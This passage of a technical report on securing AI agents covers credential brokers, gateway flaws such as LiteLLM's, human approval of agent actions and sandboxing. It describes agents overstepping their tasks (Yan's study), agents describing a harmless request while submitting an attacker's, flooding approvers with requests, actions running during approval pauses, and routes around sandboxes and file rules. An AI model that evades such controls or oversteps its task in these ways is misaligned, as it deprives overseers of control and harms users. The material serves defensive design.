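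3. The gateway checks the key, then checks whether the profile allows the lookup. If it does not, the gateway returns an error and logs the refusal, and the order system receives nothing.
4. If the profile allows the call, the gateway takes the real token from the store and adds it to the outgoing request.
5. The order system checks the token and returns the record, which the gateway passes to the agent without the token.

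Kodathala includes a similar broker in aiAuthZ, where the agent refers to each secret by name.

The agent still holds a secret, the gateway key, but a thief who copies it can use it only where the policy applies. By default, a key in Tuskira's gateway is not tied to a profile, and the caller can name any profile in the request, so a leaked key gives access to whatever the most permissive profile allows. If the administrator ties the key to one profile, a thief gets only that profile's tools, and Tuskira's example profile for automated builds permits only one tool. In aiAuthZ, a stolen agent token is not enough, because each call must also cite a user's signed message.

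### What a broker leaves exposed

Installing a broker does not cancel existing credentials. If the retailer moves the database password into the broker and deletes the workspace file, any other copy still works, including one in a backup, a log or an old version of the source code. To stop every earlier copy from working, the retailer has to change the password at the database and give the new one only to the broker.

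That works only for credentials the retailer knows about. PocketOS's token would have been easy to miss in an inventory of database logins, because someone had created it to manage web domains. The retailer would do better to ask each backend and cloud provider for a list of all active credentials, and revoke those with no current purpose, than to search the agent's machine for files that look like secrets.

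A broker also supplies the credential for any call the policy allows, whatever prompted it. If a hostile message leads the support agent to look up the wrong customer, the broker adds the token as usual. With the raw SQL tool, the agent never learns the password but can use all of the account's permissions through the statements it writes. A broker therefore does not replace least privilege.

The broker also does not control what happens to data after the backend returns it. An address from a permitted lookup enters the model's context, and the agent can copy it into a message or save it to a file. The result may also contain another credential. Protecting the data itself requires keeping some of it away from the agent.

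### Giving the agent references instead of values

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) extends the idea of a broker from passwords to the data that tools return. Its example is an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to someone for approval.

When the agent requests the invoice, a gateway puts the original in a protected store. The agent receives a reference ID, such as INV_42, and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. It can plan with the summary and pass the ID to other tools, but it cannot exchange the ID for the full invoice. To send the invoice, the agent proposes an email that contains the ID and names the recipient. A policy engine checks the complete request. Only a separate program, the executor, can call the email service. It confirms that the approved request has not changed, retrieves the invoice and sends the email.

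The gateway uses a secret key to generate the reference ID, which is an unpredictable string. The ID is not an encrypted copy of the invoice, so an attacker who steals it has nothing to decrypt. The store also records which user and session the ID belongs to, when it expires, and which destinations may receive the data. Much the same bindings can protect a token.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on 496 cases from AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks inside multi-agent systems. They used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. The table compares SecureClaw with an unprotected agent and with Faramesh, another defence.

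| Where protected data leaked | No defence | Faramesh | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measured channel | 94.0% | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| Messages between agents | 92.7% | 92.7% | 0.2% |
| Shared or long-term memory | 51.6% | 51.6% | 0.0% |

Faramesh made no difference to these leaks, but on a different benchmark, Agent Security Bench, both Faramesh and SecureClaw stopped every attack. Against the unprotected agent, 91.7% of those attacks succeeded. The difference between Faramesh's two results supports Ma and Schmid's argument that controlling an agent's actions does not keep data confidential once the agent has read it. But SecureClaw also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 60.8%.

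Data gets through mainly in the summaries. Ma and Schmid can prove that the agent never receives the protected values if there are no summaries, but the version they tested includes them because an agent often needs some information to plan. A summary keeps up to eight items from each part of a record and up to 512 characters of each text field, and replaces identifiers such as email addresses and account numbers with tokens. Most customer complaints are probably shorter than 512 characters, so the retailer's agent could receive nearly all of a complaint's text.

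SecureClaw also depends on sensitive fields being labeled correctly and on every sensitive read going through the gateway. If the agent can open the nightly export from its shell, it gets the original values instead of reference IDs. The guarantees also fail if an attacker takes over the gateway or the executor.

### The gateway as a store of secrets

A broker moves secrets from many laptops and configuration files into one place. This makes them easier to replace and monitor, but a flaw in the gateway can then expose all of them at once.

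LiteLLM shows how serious this can be. Organisations use it to manage their keys for AI providers, enforce budgets and connect models to tools through MCP. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Wiz, says LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments Wiz has data on. A single installation can hold a key for every AI provider the organisation uses, and every prompt and response passes through it.

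Wiz found a flaw in how LiteLLM checked callers who connected through MCP. The software had to accept both its own keys and tokens intended for services behind it. When a credential failed the check for LiteLLM's own keys, a fallback meant for those other tokens let the request continue, even if the credential was invalid everywhere. NIST's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026), the US government's public record of the flaw, lists a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and a fix in version 1.84.0. An attacker could list and call the configured tools and reach the services connected to them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026). The installation's settings determined which tools the attacker could reach.

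The gateway would use its own password for the backend on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker did not need to steal one. The resulting request would look to the backend like any other from the gateway. Binding the backend's credential to the gateway's address or private key would not have helped, because the request did come from the gateway.

Wiz observed attackers using the flaw against decoy systems that it runs to attract them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2, 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). NIST had published its record of the flaw, which listed the fixed version, on July 8. Installations that had not been updated in those eight weeks were still exposed.

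Some operators had left their gateways open, so an attacker needed no software flaw to get in. Of 3,074 LiteLLM installations that Wiz found on the public internet, 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no authentication. Anyone who connected to one of these could act as an administrator. A second flaw, since fixed, let an administrator run code on the gateway's machine with full privileges. Shriki also describes how an administrator can obtain the gateway's cloud credentials through a feature that forwards requests. LiteLLM's developers do not regard this as a vulnerability and have not changed it. An attacker could therefore move from the gateway into the surrounding cloud account, which may hold data that no tool exposes.

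CVE-2026-59822 is one of several security problems reported in LiteLLM. In the spring, a flaw in LiteLLM's key check exposed its database, and attackers exploited it within days of its disclosure (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*). CISA has also confirmed attacks on a third flaw, a command injection (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*). In October, Woollacott (2026) reported more flaws in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. Kodathala cites an attack in which someone published versions of LiteLLM containing a backdoor, which users downloaded about 47,000 times in three hours. LiteLLM's popularity attracts both attackers and researchers, so this record does not prove that it is less secure than other gateways.

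A deployer can limit the damage from a compromised gateway by keeping it off the public internet, installing fixes quickly and giving each backend account narrow permissions. Keeping long-lived secrets in a separate system, as Snap does for outside services, also helps. If that system gives the gateway only short-lived credentials, an intruder can misuse them while in control of the gateway but cannot steal keys that work for months.

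## Does human confirmation make a raw action safe?

Human confirmation can stop a harmful raw action, but it offers a weaker guarantee than a policy does. When the invented retailer's agent calls the customer lookup, the gateway can guarantee that the effect is within policy. The raw SQL tool runs any statement that a person confirms, so the gateway can guarantee only that somebody approved the text. Whether the effect is acceptable depends on what that person saw and understood. Confirmation also doesn't stop an agent from bypassing the tool and querying the database from its shell.

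Many products still rely on confirmation. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems asked for some form of approval while the agent was running. That survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that most of these prompts show a raw command on a single line, with little else to help the person decide.

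### What the text of a statement leaves out

Suppose a manager at the retailer asks the agent to remove customers who have not ordered anything for three years. The agent proposes this statement:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2023-12-01';`

The statement matches the request, and a manager who knows a little SQL would probably approve it. But the text does not show how many customers meet the condition. The manager expects about 900. Years ago, however, the retailer imported 40,000 customers from an older system and gave them all a placeholder order date of January 1, 2000. The statement would delete them too, including people who ordered last week through a part of the shop that never updates that date.

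The database also has rules that do not appear in the statement. The retailer has set up a cascade, so deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders, which the finance department needs. There is also a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a row changes. This one calls an outside service that emails each deleted customer to confirm that the account is closed.

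Shell commands can be just as opaque. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a short command that runs a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it authorizes all the code in the script. Of the 290 reports in that study, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files.

A row count would expose the largest mistake in the retailer's example. Before asking for approval, the gateway can count the customers who meet the condition, and a count of 40,900 would alarm the manager even if they didn't know SQL. The count covers only the customers table, though, so it would not reveal the lost orders.

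A dry run could show the manager how many orders the deletion would remove, as well as how many customers. Databases can group changes into a transaction, then keep or undo them all together. The gateway could start a transaction, run the deletion, count the rows removed from each table, and undo the deletion.

A dry run could do harm in this case, because undoing a transaction restores the database but cannot recall an email. The retailer would have to disable the trigger first or run the test on a copy. Some statements cannot be undone this way. MySQL and MariaDB, for example, make a table deletion permanent immediately, a trap that Kaya and colleagues included in their scripted tests. An open transaction can also block other users from the affected rows, so the gateway has to undo the test, wait for the manager's answer, and then run the statement again, by which time the data may have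 changed.

The gateway or another trusted component must produce the preview. If the agent reports the row count, the manager is still relying on the agent's own description.

Rolling back a transaction cannot undo a disclosure either, so if a statement reads card numbers, the gateway would have to withhold the results until a person approves their release.

### Four questions about an approval

Even with a good preview, an approval can fail in several ways. A deployer can check for them with four questions:

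- Did the approval come from the person?
- Did the person see the real action?
- Did exactly that action run?
- Was it a good decision?

Software can do a lot to settle all but the last. Kodathala and colleagues borrow their standard for approvals from online payments. European rules require the code that a payer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee, so a thief cannot use it for a different payment. Similarly, an approval protects an agent's action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. The researchers divide this standard into seven properties.

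| Property | What it requires | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent cannot read, forge or give the approval | Did it come from the person? |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify that the person's device signed this action | Did it come from the person? |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the display from the action itself, and different actions look different | Did the person see the real action? |
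| Effect binding | The action that runs is the one the person approved | Did exactly that action run? |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and permits at most one execution | Did exactly that action run? |
| Scope integrity | Permission for "similar" actions covers only the variations the person accepted | Did exactly that action run? |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by sending many requests | Was it a good decision? |

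Their gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), is built to provide all seven. It gives what this report's terms call an effect-bound approval, as follows:

1. The gateway converts the agent's call into a standard record of the tool, the arguments and every recipient, and stores it.
2. It computes a digest of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. The person opens a page on their phone, which the gateway builds from the stored record. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box, with a label warning that it may be false.
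4. If the person approves, a cryptographic key on the phone signs a message that includes the digest.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used, and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses.

The researchers used the proof tool Tamarin to verify the binding and single-use properties. The proof that a person approved the effect assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the page, that only the phone's owner can register the first key, and that the page is honest. The last assumption is necessary because the phone signs the message without displaying its contents.

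For a raw action, "exactly that action" means its exact text. ASU's record of the retailer's deletion would include the SQL statement, so the gateway could guarantee that the approved statement was the one that ran, but the record would not include the 40,900 customers or their orders.

### How much binding and a trusted display help

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU with 27,108 scripted trials, 609 attacks from AgentDojo, simulated approvers and 15 language models. No human subjects took part, and the researchers assumed how often the simulated approvers would make mistakes, so the results do not show how often real people catch an attack.

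Binding each approval to a single action gave the clearest results. When an approval covered a whole session instead, attackers succeeded every time they changed the arguments after approval, reused the approval, or applied it to a new recipient. ASU blocked all three attacks.

Binding does not help if the person approves the wrong action. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent described the user's harmless request while submitting the attacker's. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of attacks succeeded. With ASU's display, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without confirmation.

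That result assumes an approver who compares the whole display with the task and never misses a difference, which no person could do. The researchers also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible. For that approver, ASU's display made no difference, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate to 5%.

The 15 language models acted as automated approvers, a job some products already give them. They judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. In one attack, the user wanted to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when they saw the display the gateway had built.

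Overall, the models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted display. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests with the trusted display, compared with none with the description. Of those 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder text that the researchers had put in the messages, which was a flaw in the test. Without those 88, the refusal rate would be about 2%. Still, a more detailed display gives any approver more to object to.

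Asking for confirmation on a phone had no measurable advantage over asking on a trusted display on the agent's own computer, because none of the experiments involved tampering with that computer's screen. The phone is useful if an attacker might control the computer, or if someone needs a signed record later.

ASU was much weaker against flooding, in which an agent sends request after request until the person gives in. Each request that reaches the person is another chance for them to make a mistake. Flooding always succeeded against the simulated approver when requests were unlimited, and succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials when they were limited.

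### What existing approval features provide

The same study audited approval features in ten frameworks for building agents. Of the eight features in which it could measure effect binding, three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to change after approval. None of the seven features tested for flooding limited the number of approval requests, and in five frameworks an agent could raise 20 requests in a single turn. The audit covered default behaviour, and a careful developer could close several of these gaps.

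Elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol, lets a server send the user a question. In one test, a server sent the same question for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. Both payments ran after the user accepted, because the answer was not tied to either one. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode, which keeps them away from the agent's application.

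Two better designs, Google's protocol for payments by agents and Microsoft's design for approvals, both blocked attempts to change an action after approval. They still had other weaknesses. For example, a sample display for Google's protocol could make two different payees look the same.

### Tying approval to the impact and the current data

OpenPort, the gateway specification by Zhu and colleagues, goes beyond the text of the call. Before a risky change, the agent can request a "preflight", in which the server computes a summary of the impact. The server then combines the summary with the call and returns a hash, which is a fingerprint like ASU's digest:

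*preflight hash = H(tool, arguments, computed impact)*

If the policy requires a preflight, the server runs the call only if the agent supplies a hash that matches the server's own. For the retailer's deletion, the impact might be "40,900 customers and all their orders". An agent could not get approval for a small deletion and then submit a larger one, because the hashes would differ.

The set of matching customers can still change between the preflight and the approval. Suppose the retailer fixes the placeholder dates, and the preflight now finds 900 customers. By the time the manager approves the deletion that evening, one of the 900 has placed an order and another customer has passed the three-year mark. The count is still 900, so the hash could still match even though the set of customers has changed.

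OpenPort's optional state witness addresses this. The server also takes a fingerprint of the relevant data, such as a version number for each affected record:

*state witness = H(current state of the affected data)*

The server computes the witness again just before execution and rejects the action if the witness has changed. The agent then has to run a new preflight and get a new approval. In a busy database this could happen often, so the retailer would need to choose a witness that covers only the records that matter.

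Both protections depend on functions that developers must write for each tool. That is manageable for a typed tool such as "close one account", where the developer knows which records will change. For raw SQL, the impact function would have to work out the effect of any statement the agent might write, probably through a dry run with the limits described above. If the function left out the emails, the hash would tie the manager's approval to an incomplete summary.

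In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) apply similar checks to the reasons an agent gives for an action. Their gateway treats the stated reason as a set of claims and compares them with its own records of the request, the policy and the call. A false claim can block the action, but the stated reason can never authorize it, however persuasive it is. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction, and the gateway let none of those 96 through. The design also requires the gateway to reload the current facts before running an approved draft, but they have not tested that step because the prototype only creates drafts.

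### Actions that run while the person is deciding

An agent can keep acting while a person decides whether to approve an action, though the person will probably assume it has stopped to wait. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks and found that in five, an action started in parallel with the approval request ran while the person was still deciding, so a refusal came too late to prevent it. The sixth, CrewAI, had no approval step before execution in the version Khan tested, only a review afterwards.

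At the retailer, the agent might request approval for the deletion and, in the same step, call a separate tool to notify customers that their accounts are closed. The messages would go out while the deletion waited for approval.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in one of the frameworks, LangGraph, to find out which actions a pause blocks. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. Developers can therefore avoid the problem by making every consequential action depend on the approval, but they have to know to do this.

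Khan also ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce parallel calls. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

These figures mostly measure how often each model requested the consequential action alongside other calls. Khan's test program put the approval request on one branch and the action on another, so the action ran whenever a model did this. The models are also older, and newer ones may behave differently.

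The problem may be rarer in ordinary work. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that Khan did not write, the models usually looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. But 9 of the 52 GPT-4o batches that would have needed approval contained two or more changes. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each called for two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it made both at once in all 500 runs.

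Resuming after an approval can cause errors too. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so an action that ran just before the pause, such as issuing a refund, runs a second time. Khan found this in both the Python and JavaScript versions.

Khan's remedy is a separate gate, outside the framework, that holds every action until someone decides. The gate stopped all 215 of the early actions, but it works only if every action goes through it. Khan enforces this for network traffic in the operating system's kernel.

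### Whether people make good decisions

The largest study of how people answer these prompts is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore also arranged an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through their coding work.

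Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, which uses a model to check each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and an engineer might be more careful with a live company database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

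People without a software background also approve actions they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action allowed those seven 40.3% of the time. Of these participants, 35.3% let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a person can welcome help they did not request.

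Yan asked another group to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. That left most decisions for later, when they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked fewer excessive actions than the group that reviewed every action individually.

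A better confirmation prompt can improve decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, and nothing in the request showed that the agent had earlier copied the raw invoices into that file.

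Each volunteer used one of four prompts that gave increasing amounts of help. The most helpful prompt stated the combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
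| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description.

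The rate of harmful approvals varied widely across the three experiments. It was 86% in Anthropic's, 24% to 55% in the one by Hossain and colleagues, and 40% among the people who approved every action in Yan's. One likely reason is how often people encountered a harmful request, which was half the time for Hossain's volunteers, 7 times in 18 for Yan's, and once in a whole session for Anthropic's. People who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one. Bad requests are probably rare in real work, so Anthropic's setting may be the most realistic in this respect, although the studies differed in many other ways.

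### Habit and misplaced confidence

Confirmation prompts may become less effective as people get used to them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for about seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and reviewing code takes longer than answering a permission prompt.

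Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 64% of all respondents.

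Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey cannot show what caused the difference.

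Some users turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of its 290 reports partly to automatic approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. A deployer who adds prompts to make an agent safer may therefore cause users to think about fewer decisions.

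Putting more effort into a review is not always enough to catch a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents, ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The retailer's manager could similarly find no errors in the SQL but never check how many customers it would delete.

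### When confirmation works best

However, a person can know things that no policy contains. The manager knows that the shop has about 900 inactive customers, and would recognise 40,900 as wrong even without a written rule. Confirmation is most useful when it draws on this kind of knowledge, and when requests are rare, easy to understand and reversible.

Confirmation works better when prompts are rare, because each one uses some of the person's attention. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to say yes with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions with no prompts, 35% with prompts about everything, and 31% with prompts only about amounts and new payees. The difference between the last two is small and depends on the assumed rate of fatigue. Still, the results suggest that a deployer can remove many prompts without losing much protection if the remaining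 ones cover the riskiest actions.

People also seem to judge more critically when they can understand what they are approving. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that the same people do not approve everything automatically. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people deceived through agents, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make the facts easy to check.

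Being able to undo an action limits the harm from a wrong approval. It also matters to users, according to interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The retailer could have the agent mark old accounts as inactive and delete them only after 30 days. If the manager approved too many, staff could restore them, as long as the change triggered no emails in the meantime.

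The retailer could therefore replace its common SQL jobs with typed tools and keep the raw SQL tool for unusual ones. For the unusual jobs, the gateway would compute the impact, show it to the person who requested the work, hold the agent's other actions, and run the stored statement only if the data had not changed. That would make the deletion much safer.

Human confirmation would do less to protect payment data, because a statement that reads card numbers may look like any other report and sets off no cascade. The SQL tool can therefore still expose that data unless the database or the gateway refuses such statements even after someone approves them.

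## How can the other routes be closed, and what does it cost?

A deployer can close most routes around a gateway. The weakest measures depend on the model following its instructions, while the strongest are limits in the operating system, the network or the backend that hold whatever the agent does. These limits can also remove abilities that agents use for their work, which is often the main drawback.

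### Instructions and configuration checks

The easiest measure is to tell the agent to use the gateway, but this does not close the other routes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the text files that set up agents such as OpenClaw as suggestions, because only the model applies their security rules, and text it reads later can override them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code likewise warns that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what the program allows. Instructions can still make an agent less likely to use an open route, as clearer rules did in the security exercises that MindStudio describes.

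A deployer can also check the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gateway's. Kodathala's aiAuthZ comes with a checker that reads the configuration files of common agent programs and reports a failure if the gateway is present but built-in shell, file or web tools are still on. In a test, it passed a locked-down configuration and failed one with overlapping tools. Kodathala recommends running it automatically with every software change, since a check done only at setup would miss a tool that someone turns on later.

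The check finds a problem but does not stop the agent from using the tool. It also covers only tools, so the invented retailer could pass it even if a database password and a nightly export were still in the agent's workspace.

### Removing the overlapping tools

Removing a tool is a stronger control than discouraging its use. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names the whole shell tool removes it, so the model can no longer call it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a similar approach in the open-source agent OpenDev, which shows each helper agent only the tools on that helper's list.

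A narrower rule, such as one against a particular delete command, blocks only the commands that match it and leaves the shell available. Anthropic warns that the same program can run in a form the rule does not match, so such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Removing the shell closes only the routes that need it. The retailer's agent could still open the nightly export with a file tool or read complaints through the second tool server. The agent would also lose everything useful it did with the shell.

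### File rules and operating-system sandboxes

If a deployer keeps the shell, a Claude Code rule against reading a file covers only some of the shell commands that can read it. The rule applies to Claude's file tools and to common shell commands that name the file, but not to a script that opens the file or a command that reads files without naming them.

To cover those cases, the deployer has to turn on the sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on shell commands and every process they start. With the sandbox on, Claude Code also applies its rules against reading files to those processes. But according to Anthropic's sandbox guide, Claude's file tool can still read a path that the deployer blocks only in the sandbox settings. The retailer should therefore protect its password file with a file rule and also turn on the sandbox.

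The sandbox has other gaps. Tool servers on the same computer and commands that Claude Code starts automatically run outside it, with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default, and if it cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside it. If an existing rule allows that command without a prompt, the second attempt also runs without one.

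An administrator can turn off these retries and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable. To put every tool behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment with its own files and network settings.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a broader sandbox that covers both built-in file operations and the commands Codex starts, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *Permissions* adds that a deployer can let the agent write to a folder but block specific files inside it, such as those containing passwords. In the default mode for editing a workspace, commands have no network access unless the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

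The deployer also needs to control who can change the settings. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code (2026) notes that users cannot override a centrally managed deny rule but can widen what sandboxed commands may read. Anthropic offers administrators a lock to stop users from widening that access.

File rules also depend on the program that applies them. In all four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that checks file access has the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over the program could therefore bypass the check. An operating system limit is harder to bypass because the system enforces it outside the agent's program.

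### Why a rule must identify the resource itself

A rule can be in the right place and still fail because it checks only the requested name. Suppose the retailer forbids its agent to read the nightly export, but the workspace contains a link to the export with a harmless name. The link's name passes the check, and the operating system opens the export.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, attributes many published flaws in coding agents to this gap between a name and the object behind it. Besides file paths, the gap affects:

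- **Commands.** An option can make an approved program do something that the rule did not anticipate.
- **Code repositories.** Settings stored with the code can cause an approved program to run other code.
- **Files for other programs.** The agent can write a file that looks like ordinary project data, and a developer's own software may later run it outside the sandbox.
- **Approvals.** A person can approve a request for one file, and the name can lead to a different file by the time the request runs.

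Databases have the same problem. A rule that blocks the customers table by name does not cover a copy of its card numbers in another table.

The remedy is to find out what a name leads to before deciding whether to allow access. Claude Code does this for links by checking both the path the model requests and the file that path leads to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do.

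Commey's own system, ZTAC, extends the idea to programs, network addresses and approvals. It runs the agent in a sandbox where the agent cannot read its workspace, start programs or use the network. The agent has to ask a trusted program outside the sandbox, which identifies the object the request leads to and applies the policy to that object. The trusted program confirms that it has reached the same object before acting. Each approval covers one use of that object.

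Commey assumed that an attacker already controls the agent and tested several defences with 74 scripted attacks. The command sandbox in the table is modelled on those in current coding agents.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Held for a person to review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| Same list plus a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 18 |
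| ZTAC without the sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 |

The command sandbox did little because it confined only the commands the agent started, and even those could still read files anywhere on the machine. It had no effect on files that a developer's software ran later.

Complete mediation matters even on one computer. Without the outer sandbox, ZTAC's trusted program had the same checks as in the full system, but all ten attacks in which the agent bypassed the program succeeded.

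The two attacks that defeated full ZTAC hid a secret in traffic to an address the policy allowed. The 14 attacks held for review remain harmless only if the reviewer refuses them, which people often fail to do.

Commey designed both the system and the attacks, so an independent attacker might do better. While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found and fixed eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of which were gaps between a name and an object. Even a system built to close these gaps had seven of them, so deployers should expect some in their own rules.

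The protection keeps some ordinary work from being completed. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven workflows. The delay was small, 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds for the programs that Commey measured.

### Making the gateway the only way out

Egress control limits which network destinations the agent's machine can reach. Kodathala supplies a deployment profile that puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host computer's files. A built-in shell would still work there, but it could not connect to the database.

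Kodathala considers this stronger than the configuration check but weaker than a credential broker, which leaves no long-lived secrets on the agent's machine. That ranking makes sense for routes that require a credential. But the retailer's nightly export opens without a password, so a broker would not protect it, while keeping the file off the agent's machine would.

Network controls do not cover everything an agent can do. Khan, whose gate holds an agent's actions until a person decides, compares several ways to force those actions through it:

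| Measure | What enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code wrapped around each tool | Developers' discipline | Every tool that developers wrap | Any tool they forget |
| Automatic check of the program's code | Best-effort analysis | Direct calls to listed functions | Indirect calls and code inside outside packages |
| Isolated network | The operating system's routing | All network traffic from the confined program | Files, local channels between programs, and shared memory |
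| Filter on network connections | The operating system's kernel | Attempts to connect or send to any address except the gate's | Files, local channels between programs, and shared memory |
| Filter on other system operations | The operating system's kernel | File writes, local channels and shared memory, in the tested setup | Any channel the deployer does not restrict |

The remaining channels matter because an agent can cause an effect without using the network itself, for example by writing a file that another program picks up and sends. Khan tested a tool that tried to write a file, open a local channel and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the kernel filter and failed with it.

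A network restriction also makes mistakes easier to notice. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the tool works normally and nobody notices that it skips the gate. With a network restriction in place, the same tool fails with an error the first time it tries to connect, and the developer has to fix it.

Khan aimed to stop unapproved actions, so these file controls restrict writing. A deployer who wants to keep data confidential must also restrict reading. The simplest way is to keep the data out of the agent's environment.

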